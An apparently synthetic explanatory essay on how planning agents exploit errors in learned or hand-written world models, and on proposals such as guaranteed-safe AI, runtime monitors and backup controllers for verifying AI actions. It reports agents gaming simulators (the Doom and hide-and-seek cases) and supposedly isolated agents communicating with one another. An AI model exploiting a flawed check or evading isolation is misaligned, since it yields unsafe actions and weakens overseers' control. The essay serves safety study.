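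The agent also makes worse choices when the simulator is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 1, and the simulator estimates this almost exactly. The agent also considers 100 strange plans whose true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the simulator's errors about them have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking strange plan will have an estimated value of about 2.8, so the agent will almost always prefer it to the familiar one, even though its true value will average about 0.56.

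Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate sceptically, by combining it with what the analyst believed beforehand. For the strange plans this means multiplying the estimate by

0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2

which cuts 2.8 to 0.56, and the agent then correctly chooses the familiar plan. The correction removes the curse if the numbers in it are right. Ben-Haim asks where an analyst would get them, and the question is especially hard here, because someone would have to know how wrong the simulator is about plans that nobody has tried.

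### Searching until something passes

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution, so searching a million plans inflates the result only about twice as much as searching 100. But a faulty program can be almost perfect on most plans and completely wrong on a few.

Suppose a simulator wrongly passes one unsafe plan in 10,000. If an agent tries n unsafe plans, the chance that at least one passes is

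1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This is about 10% for 1,000 plans, 63% for 10,000 and 99.995% for 100,000. In the last case about ten unsafe plans would pass.

The calculation assumes that the simulator's mistakes are independent from plan to plan. If the 100,000 plans are 1,000 basic plans with 100 small variations each, and all the variations of a basic plan pass or fail together, the chance of any wrong pass drops to about 10%, but a wrong pass then lets through 100 unsafe plans at once. A guided search can produce more wrong passes than the calculation predicts. If each round doubled the share of wrongly passed plans among the candidates, ten rounds would raise it from one in 10,000 to about one in ten.

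Passing an unsafe plan does harm only if the agent then chooses that plan. If ten unsafe plans and 990 safe ones pass, an agent that picks among them at random will choose an unsafe one 1% of the time. An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward may choose an unsafe one nearly every time, if plans become cheap or fast by cutting a safety margin.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the fault, because a tester who tried 1,000 unsafe plans at random would have a 90% chance of never seeing the simulator wrongly pass one. To keep the risk from a search of 100,000 plans below 1%, the simulator could wrongly pass only about one unsafe plan in ten million. Showing this would take about 30 million trials without a mistake, by the counting rule used for forecasts. This helps explain why some researchers want proofs that cover every action an agent might take.

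### How small an error is enough

A mathematical result suggests that the problem will not disappear as simulators improve. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) call a world model exploitable if it ranks one controller above another that performs better in the real environment. They prove that if an agent can freely make small adjustments to the probability of each action, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the agent's possible controllers in exactly the order of their real performance. The result excludes cases where every controller scores the same.

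The proof uses geometry to compare how small adjustments to a controller change its real score and its score in the model. Unless the two scores always rise fastest in the same direction, some adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if the agent considers only controllers close to the best.

This is compatible with the good rankings that Ariq and Ahmad got from their learned model, because they were ranking controllers that already existed. The theorem guarantees only that a wrongly ranked pair exists among all possible controllers. A search may not find that pair, and the difference may not matter.

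To deal with the size of the difference, Bhamidipaty and colleagues calculate a safe horizon, which is how many steps ahead an agent can plan before the model and reality could seriously disagree about which of two controllers is better:

H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The tolerance ε is the largest disagreement the designer will accept, and δ is the model's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next. With ε at 1 and δ at 0.01, the horizon is 11 steps. Cutting δ to 0.0001 extends the horizon to 101 steps, so planning about ten times as far requires a model 100 times as accurate.

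The formula applies only to environments with a finite number of states and actions. It also requires the model's largest error across all of them, but a benchmark score is usually an average.

### Agents that exploited their simulators

In the classic experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a network on 10,000 games of the video game Doom played at random, then trained an agent entirely inside the network's version of the game. The agent had to dodge fireballs, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early trials, the agent found two tricks that don't work in the real game. It could move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing, and if a fireball began to form anyway, it could move in a way that made the fireball disappear.

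Their remedy was to add randomness to the learned game, controlled by a setting called temperature.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the agents with near-perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the agent did not cause this, because the monsters in the learned game never fired whatever it did. Adding randomness to the learned game helped a great deal, but Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing the agents in the real game, since scores in the learned game were highest at the worst temperature.

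Simulators written by hand have the same weakness. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a physics program. The hiders first won by picking up a wall and running away forever, so the researchers enclosed the playing area. Later the seekers learned to surf on a box, which worked because the program let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to force ramps out through the new walls. Each repair fixed a fault the researchers had seen, but further training uncovered others.

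Agents can also surprise the people who design the systems they run on. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another.

A surprising result can be valid. Dharna and colleagues also describe a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake but that helped it win the game. A computer can apply the rules of Go exactly, so a game won in simulation would also be a win on a real board. When a physics program is imperfect, people have to check whether the agent has found a better method or a bug.

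### When more planning makes plans worse

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured what happens as a search continues. In one of their tasks, called Wall, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. A planner tries 300 sequences of actions in a learned world model, keeps the 30 that score best there, and generates new sequences similar to those. It normally does this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues carried out the plan from every round in a conventional simulator, which stood in for reality.

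The plans succeeded on 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's ratings of the plans kept rising. By round 30, the planner was failing 52% of the problems it had solved earlier.

The cause was a mistake in the training data. In the pictures, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model had learned both, so it underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's score on held-out data had looked normal.

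The team also tried several remedies on Wall, each with the same search of up to 30 rounds.

| Method | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| Standard search | 39% |
| Keep each action within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise plans on which five models disagree | 61% |
| Check the actions against the predicted movement | 76% |
| Correct the training data | 82% |

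The check on movement uses a small extra network to estimate how much action it would take to get from one predicted state to the next. The planner penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that amount. This makes the model harder, but not impossible, to exploit. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search to 60 rounds, success on Wall fell from 76% to 65% even with the check.

Limiting the actions helped less because a plan can combine ordinary actions in an unusual way. In a task where a robot arm moved a cube, only 3% of the planner's actions were outside the range of the training data, and limiting them did not reduce the share of solved problems that the planner later lost. An agent with 20 permitted actions can form about ten trillion different ten-action plans, so testing each action separately leaves nearly all of them untested.

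Long searches did not always do serious damage. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Adding the check can do harm where long searches do little damage. In one of those six combinations, it reduced success from 67% to 52%.

Letting the agent plan again after seeing the result of its first attempt worked very well on Wall. With two shorter searches of ten rounds each, the standard planner succeeded 88% of the time, and adding the check raised this only to 89%. But a second attempt helps only if the first did no lasting damage, such as flooding a street.

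### Penalties and retraining

Penalising disagreement is one of the most common remedies. Developers train several models on the same data and subtract a penalty from the reward:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

where λ sets how cautious the agent should be. As *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, explains, strong disagreement is a sign that the models are extrapolating beyond their data. This deals directly with untested questions. It works less well if the models share a mistake, which may be why it reached only 61% on Wall, where all five had learned from the same faulty records. The weather networks trained without strong cyclones all made the same mistake about Hurricane Lee, so an agent that relied on their agreement would have been confidently wrong.

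The penalty can also make an agent too cautious. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that the usual measure of disagreement mixes gaps in what the models have learned with real randomness in the environment. An agent may therefore avoid an action because its outcome depends on chance, even when the models predict the odds accurately.

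Another approach is to retrain the model on the situations the agent gets into. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers inside a video model that sometimes showed a successful grasp when the real one would have failed. A controller rewarded for these false successes learns to produce more of them. The team first trained the video model on 1,500 recordings of the original controller. After improving the controller inside the model, they made 1,000 recordings of the new controller and used them to update the model. They also started many runs inside the model just before the difficult part of a task, which left less time for errors to build up.

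Jiang and colleagues' method raised average success in the robot simulator LIBERO from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that used the same number of recordings but never updated its video model reached 50.9%. On the longest tasks, the earlier method brought no improvement, while Jiang and colleagues' method raised success from 13.8% to 35.8%. They also used a better video model, so retraining doesn't account for the whole difference. *HaWMPO* (2026), which describes another method designed to allow for a world model's false predictions, reports that success on real robots rose from 67.5% to 80.0% over two tasks.

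Developers can also look for errors before the agent finds them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes training a model on inputs changed slightly to make its predictions as bad as possible. In *RENEW* (2026), researchers repaired models of mazes by concentrating human-style preference judgements where the models were most uncertain. This reduced errors more than ordinary retraining.

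This kind of search can fail in the same way as the search it is meant to correct. *PROWL* (2026) rewarded a second agent for finding situations that a world model predicted badly. When the agent was only loosely required to behave like an existing player, it started swinging the camera around, which produced many errors that were of little use for improving the model.

### When the agent changes the target

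Retraining works for a robot's grasp because the physics stays the same while the model improves. A world model can in principle predict that opening a gate will lower the water. Prediction is much harder if the action changes how gates affect water levels or how people respond to them.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues point to a parallel in economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas warned that people change their behaviour in response to a policy, so a policy based on a model of past behaviour can fail even if the model was accurate before the policy was introduced.

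The town's agent could run into this problem even with a perfect model of the water. Suppose it can save $300,000 a year by pumping less, but doing so creates a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $10 million of damage. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the saving looks worthwhile. After several dry years, builders put up houses on the low ground, and the same flood would now do $50 million of damage. The expected loss is now $500,000 a year, which is more than the plan saves.

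The town could add the builders to the simulator, but it would need evidence of how people respond to this agent's flood control, and that evidence won't exist until the agent has been running for some time. If the changes are slow and reversible, the town can watch for new houses and update the simulator before the next decision. It can't do that if one action makes a large and permanent change, because data on the new conditions will arrive too late to affect the choice.

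## Proposals to verify AI actions against a world model

Because some damage can't be undone, some researchers want a proof that an AI system's action is safe before the system carries it out. In the best-known proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone can't give enough assurance for very capable systems, because testers may miss a rare failure and because powerful AI will create situations that nobody tested.

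### What the proof covers

The proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. The specification describes which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification, and produces a certificate that outsiders can check. The AI system can act on the world only after the verifier approves its output.

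Without a world model, a verifier can prove only facts about a program's outputs, for instance that the town's floodgate agent never orders a gate to open and close at once. To prove that the agent's orders won't flood the town, it needs a model of the water. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a British research programme, gives an example of a specification that depends on such a model:

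P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, and would not be harmed if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Here the world model has to predict both what happens if the AI acts and what happens if it does nothing.

An untrusted AI can search for the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for the check. But a valid proof establishes only that the system meets the specification "with respect to the world model", so a failure probability of zero means zero in the model.

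Software already provides examples. Proofcraft (2026), a software verification company, completed a proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, isolates programs from one another on a widely used type of processor. The proof holds under a published list of assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In such cases, the mathematics can be correct even though the model of the hardware is incomplete.

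A simple formula in the paper shows how doubt about the model carries over to the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. These figures are cautious, since many errors in a model do no harm. But ε has to hold for the actions the agent chooses, and a search for plans that look good in the simulator tends to select those it gets wrong.

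### Building and checking the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers succeeded in building it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can see inside |
| 2 | A learned system that generates cause-and-effect models, tested against models from the scientific literature |
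| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world |

The learned weather models and the video simulators for robots belong at level 1. The paper has similar scales for specifications and verifiers. For a strong guarantee, the paper calls for a verifier that can at least calculate how much of the space of possible cases it has covered, and preferably one that puts a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

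Engineers can write a world model by hand when they know or control the surroundings, as they have for some aircraft controllers. For more complicated systems, the paper suggests that language models could write the model as a readable program, or that a learning system could infer many candidate theories from data and track the probability of each. Considering many theories should make the system less likely to be confidently wrong in a new situation, though calculating their probabilities exactly is usually impractical. Deriving everything from physics takes an enormous amount of computation, and even a perfect physical theory wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and notes that sound abstractions of physical laws are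 still hard to construct.

The levels describe how people make and check a model, not whether it is adequate for a particular use. Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit the models because every certificate depends on them. An audit can find an assumption that the auditors know to be false, but is less likely to find one they share. At Chicken Creek, the modellers mostly expected the water to sink into the soil, and an audit by the same people would probably have approved that assumption.

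Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a dangerous AI system would itself have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so accurate models must be possible. But this doesn't show that anyone could obtain such a model in a form that people can audit. They also say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least states them. This is an advantage because outsiders can dispute a stated assumption, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true.

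### A model that only sets limits

The main defence is that the world model doesn't have to be accurate in the usual sense if it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do. If every outcome the model allows is safe, every real outcome is safe too. The reverse doesn't follow, because the model may also allow disasters that could never happen.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, explains this as the difference between being right and being exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 °C can be right without giving the exact temperature. The same approach can cover people if the model lists everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier shows that the plan is safe in every case.

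Suppose an agent heats a tank of 500 litres of water that must never go above 80 °C. The thermometer reads 60 °C and may be wrong by 1 °C. Each ten-minute step with the heater on adds at most 3 °C. Everything else, such as warm weather or warm water flowing in, adds at most w. After n steps of heating, the highest temperature the model allows is

60 + 1 + n × (3 + w)

If w is 1 °C, four steps give at most 77 °C, so the verifier approves them. Five steps could give 81 °C, so it refuses. If the other influences add only 0.2 °C a step and the thermometer is right, six steps would have been safe. The tank loses some heating time, but the guarantee holds even though the model can't predict what the temperature will be.

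If the engineers know only that w is below 5 °C, the verifier approves just two steps. If they can't rule out 20 °C, it refuses even one. It can't approve leaving the heater off either, because the model allows the tank to reach 81 °C by itself. The model is still sound but useless for deciding what to do.

Setting w too low is more dangerous than setting it too high. If the engineers set w at 0.1 °C but it can reach 1 °C, the verifier will approve six steps with a valid proof, and the tank could reach 85 °C.

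Even with an ideal world model, a gate that approves only actions proved safe must refuse some safe ones. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no finite formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant case once the cases become complex enough. If designers can require the agent to propose simple plans, this limit matters less than the looseness of the model.

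### Evidence for limits on untried actions

Safety now depends on whether w stays below 1 °C, including during actions that nobody has tried. Testing provides only limited assurance of this. If 299 randomly chosen steps all stay within the limit, the counting rule supports a reliability of 99% for similar steps. But if the limit failed on one step in 100, the formula above would guarantee only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps safely. The test results also may not apply to the agent's steps, because the agent doesn't choose them at random.

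Physical laws can limit the possible effects of actions that haven't been tested. A 10-kilowatt heater gives out at most 6 million joules in ten minutes, enough to warm 500 litres of water by 2.9 °C. Because energy is conserved, this limit holds however the agent switches the heater on and off, so engineers don't need to test every pattern of switching. Knowing whether an influence gets stronger or weaker as conditions change can also reduce testing. If the other sources of heat can only weaken as the tank gets hotter, a test at the coldest permitted temperature covers all the warmer ones.

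But the calculation assumes 500 litres of water. If the agent can also open a drain and empty half the tank, the same heater will warm the remaining water by 5.7 °C per step, so the 3 °C limit no longer holds. An argument from physics extends to new actions only if its premises remain true. The engineers therefore need a complete list of what the agent can change, which is easier to compile for an agent that controls one heater switch than for one with internet access.

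Limits on human behaviour have much weaker support. No conservation law restricts how many houses builders will put up on the town's low ground. The town could make the model account for any number of houses, but then every flood plan might fail verification. A maximum based on past building could prove too low once the agent's flood control attracts more builders.

The limits also have to cover more than the physical target. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) stresses that unsafe decisions can come from errors in observation, memory, execution and later updates. For example, a correct limit on heating won't protect the tank if the thermometer can be wrong by 10 °C.

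### The critics and the replies

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates claim too much for it.

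Moving a problem can be progress if the move makes it easier to solve. Engineers can check the volume of a tank and the power of a heater more easily than they can test every heating plan. The objection is stronger when the new problem is as hard as the old one, for example when a specification forbids "harm" to anyone and the world model has to predict what people will do with a piece of advice.

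Another critic, Andrew Dickson, compares the proposal with what formal verification achieves now. Engineers used formal verification to check software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered faults in the program but did not extend to a safe landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. He also argues that the most serious threats from AI involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model in enough detail. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell.

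Ammann replies that a limit doesn't require such detail. She suggests that scientists could show that a virus can't infect people by checking whether any of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole body. She accepts that this test would also exclude some useful gene therapies. Narrowing the question this way makes the problem smaller, but Dickson points out that a DNA sequence can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into a cell. The test would therefore support a guarantee against only one route to harm.

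Dickson expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods. Ammann answers that short periods can be enough if the system has a simple backup controller. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still take over after the next step or two, not that the agent's whole plan is safe.

Suppose the tank has an emergency cooler that removes at least 6 °C in each step, and w is at most 1 °C. The verifier approves one step of heating whenever the thermometer reads 75 °C or less, because the step can't take the tank past 80 °C. It approves a step with the heater off when the reading is 78 °C or less. Above 78 °C, the cooler turns on and lowers the temperature by at least 5 °C a step. The agent can therefore run the tank indefinitely, although the verifier could not approve more than four steps of heating in advance.

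This works because the danger appears quickly and the cooler can undo it. But each step could pass the test while months of heating corrode the tank. A backup also doesn't help much after an agent has released a virus or published a secret. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty when they say that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving.

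Ammann also relies on run-time monitoring, which compares new observations with the world model's predictions and hands over to the backup if they disagree. If the tank warms by 6 °C in a step when the model allows 4 °C, the monitor has detected an error in the model. Because the guarantee depends on the model, monitoring is useful for checking whether the model still holds. Some critics think a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, which is unfair to this kind of guarantee, but their objection does suggest that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name.

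A monitor can still detect a problem too late. If w can really reach 3 °C, a step of heating from a reading of 75 °C could take the tank to 82 °C before the next measurement. The agent could allow for this by heating only from readings of 73 °C or below, but then the engineers would need evidence that w never exceeds 3 °C. Even with a monitor, they still need a limit on w, though it can be looser.

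Finally, Ammann replies by narrowing the claim. She thinks the approach best suits fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She concedes that it is less suitable where outcomes depend on individuals' actions, unless those actions average out over a large group. She also doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally.

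These concessions make the proposal much more believable, but they leave out much of the original paper. Its examples include a household robot that must ensure no harm comes to people, a medical system that gives treatment advice, and an agent that designs ways to stabilise the climate. The paper describes some of its examples as ambitious and not yet achieved. For the climate agent, engineers would need sound limits on regional effects that today's climate models can't project with confidence.

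### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, the first director, planned to use AI to build "gatekeepers" that would check autonomous systems against audited world models. The programme was to demonstrate the method in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, and to fund machine-learning teams to develop the specialised AI systems it required.

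In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that machine-learning work and decided to expand its mathematical tools instead. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models had improved faster than expected, so Dalrymple now thought many of the necessary abilities would arrive without a dedicated team. The agency said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged".

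ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the demonstrations were meant to offer a safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat access. The plan assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, but ARIA concluded that events had proved this wrong. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure.

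Ammann had taken over as director by April 2026 and set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* that May, giving two reasons for the change. The programme had moved £18 million from machine learning to tools because AI was progressing fast. It would also concentrate on making society more resilient, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

None of these documents gives the failure of world models as a reason. The new plan still includes models of energy and transport systems, and it warns that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions that people have to audit. But the change postpones a useful test. Software is the easiest case for verification, because a program is already a formal object. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained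 attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. That is good evidence for verified software, but much weaker evidence that anyone can find sound limits for a power grid under an agent's control.

### Four ways to limit what the model must answer

Parker defines adequacy relative to a purpose and a context of use, but an agent that can propose anything has no usefully specific purpose or context. Developers can restore some limits, but only by restricting what the agent can do.

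Engineers can restrict the agent's actions. If the tank's agent can switch the heater on and off but can't open the drain, they know in advance what the model has to cover. *Containment Verification* (2026) takes this approach with software agents by forcing every outside effect through a boundary that a verifier has checked. Its guarantee doesn't cover an agent that finds another route, such as direct access to the network. It also doesn't cover whether the agent's messages are truthful or manipulative, because the boundary controls the type of action, not what the messages mean.

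This makes the agent less general, because it can't use a solution that nobody put on the list. A DNA synthesiser that makes only approved sequences can't make a new medicine until someone approves its sequence. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), signed by 420 scientists, accepts a similar loss of generality. It asks developers to balance the range of permitted actions against today's limited ability to predict the results, and to start by keeping models capable of cyberattacks off the internet.

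Developers can instead let the agent propose any action and use the world model only for a single cautious check, such as whether the tank could exceed 80 °C. The model then doesn't have to identify the best plan, and it can be wrong about cost, speed and everything else. But its upper bound on temperature has to hold for every proposal, so this approach needs strong evidence about a small part of the world. It suits goals that people can state as a limit, and it doesn't protect against harms outside the check. Dalrymple's example of a specification counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing, so an agent could satisfy it while letting someone come to harm that it could easily have prevented.

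Evaluators could also judge the world model, the monitor and the backup as one system. Ammann's plan would certify a main controller together with its monitor and backup. The model then has a more modest purpose, because it can be wrong fairly often if the monitor detects errors in time and the backup works. Testers can check this directly by feeding the system false predictions and seeing whether it recovers. However, the agent can act only where errors show early and the system can reach a safe state. That includes many tanks and some power grids, but not a decision to build on a flood plain.

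The most general approach is to establish the model's adequacy again for each new proposal, as a medical device manufacturer does when it writes a new context of use. This approach rules out no type of action in advance. If the floodgate agent proposes moving the gates every ten minutes, engineers can study how that would affect the gates and the channel before anyone tries it.

If each study took an hour, checking 100,000 proposals would take more than 11 years. The engineers could instead study only the plan the agent chose, using evidence from outside the simulator, such as a scale model or a cautious trial on one gate. An agent that works this way can propose almost anything, but it can't make minute-by-minute decisions.
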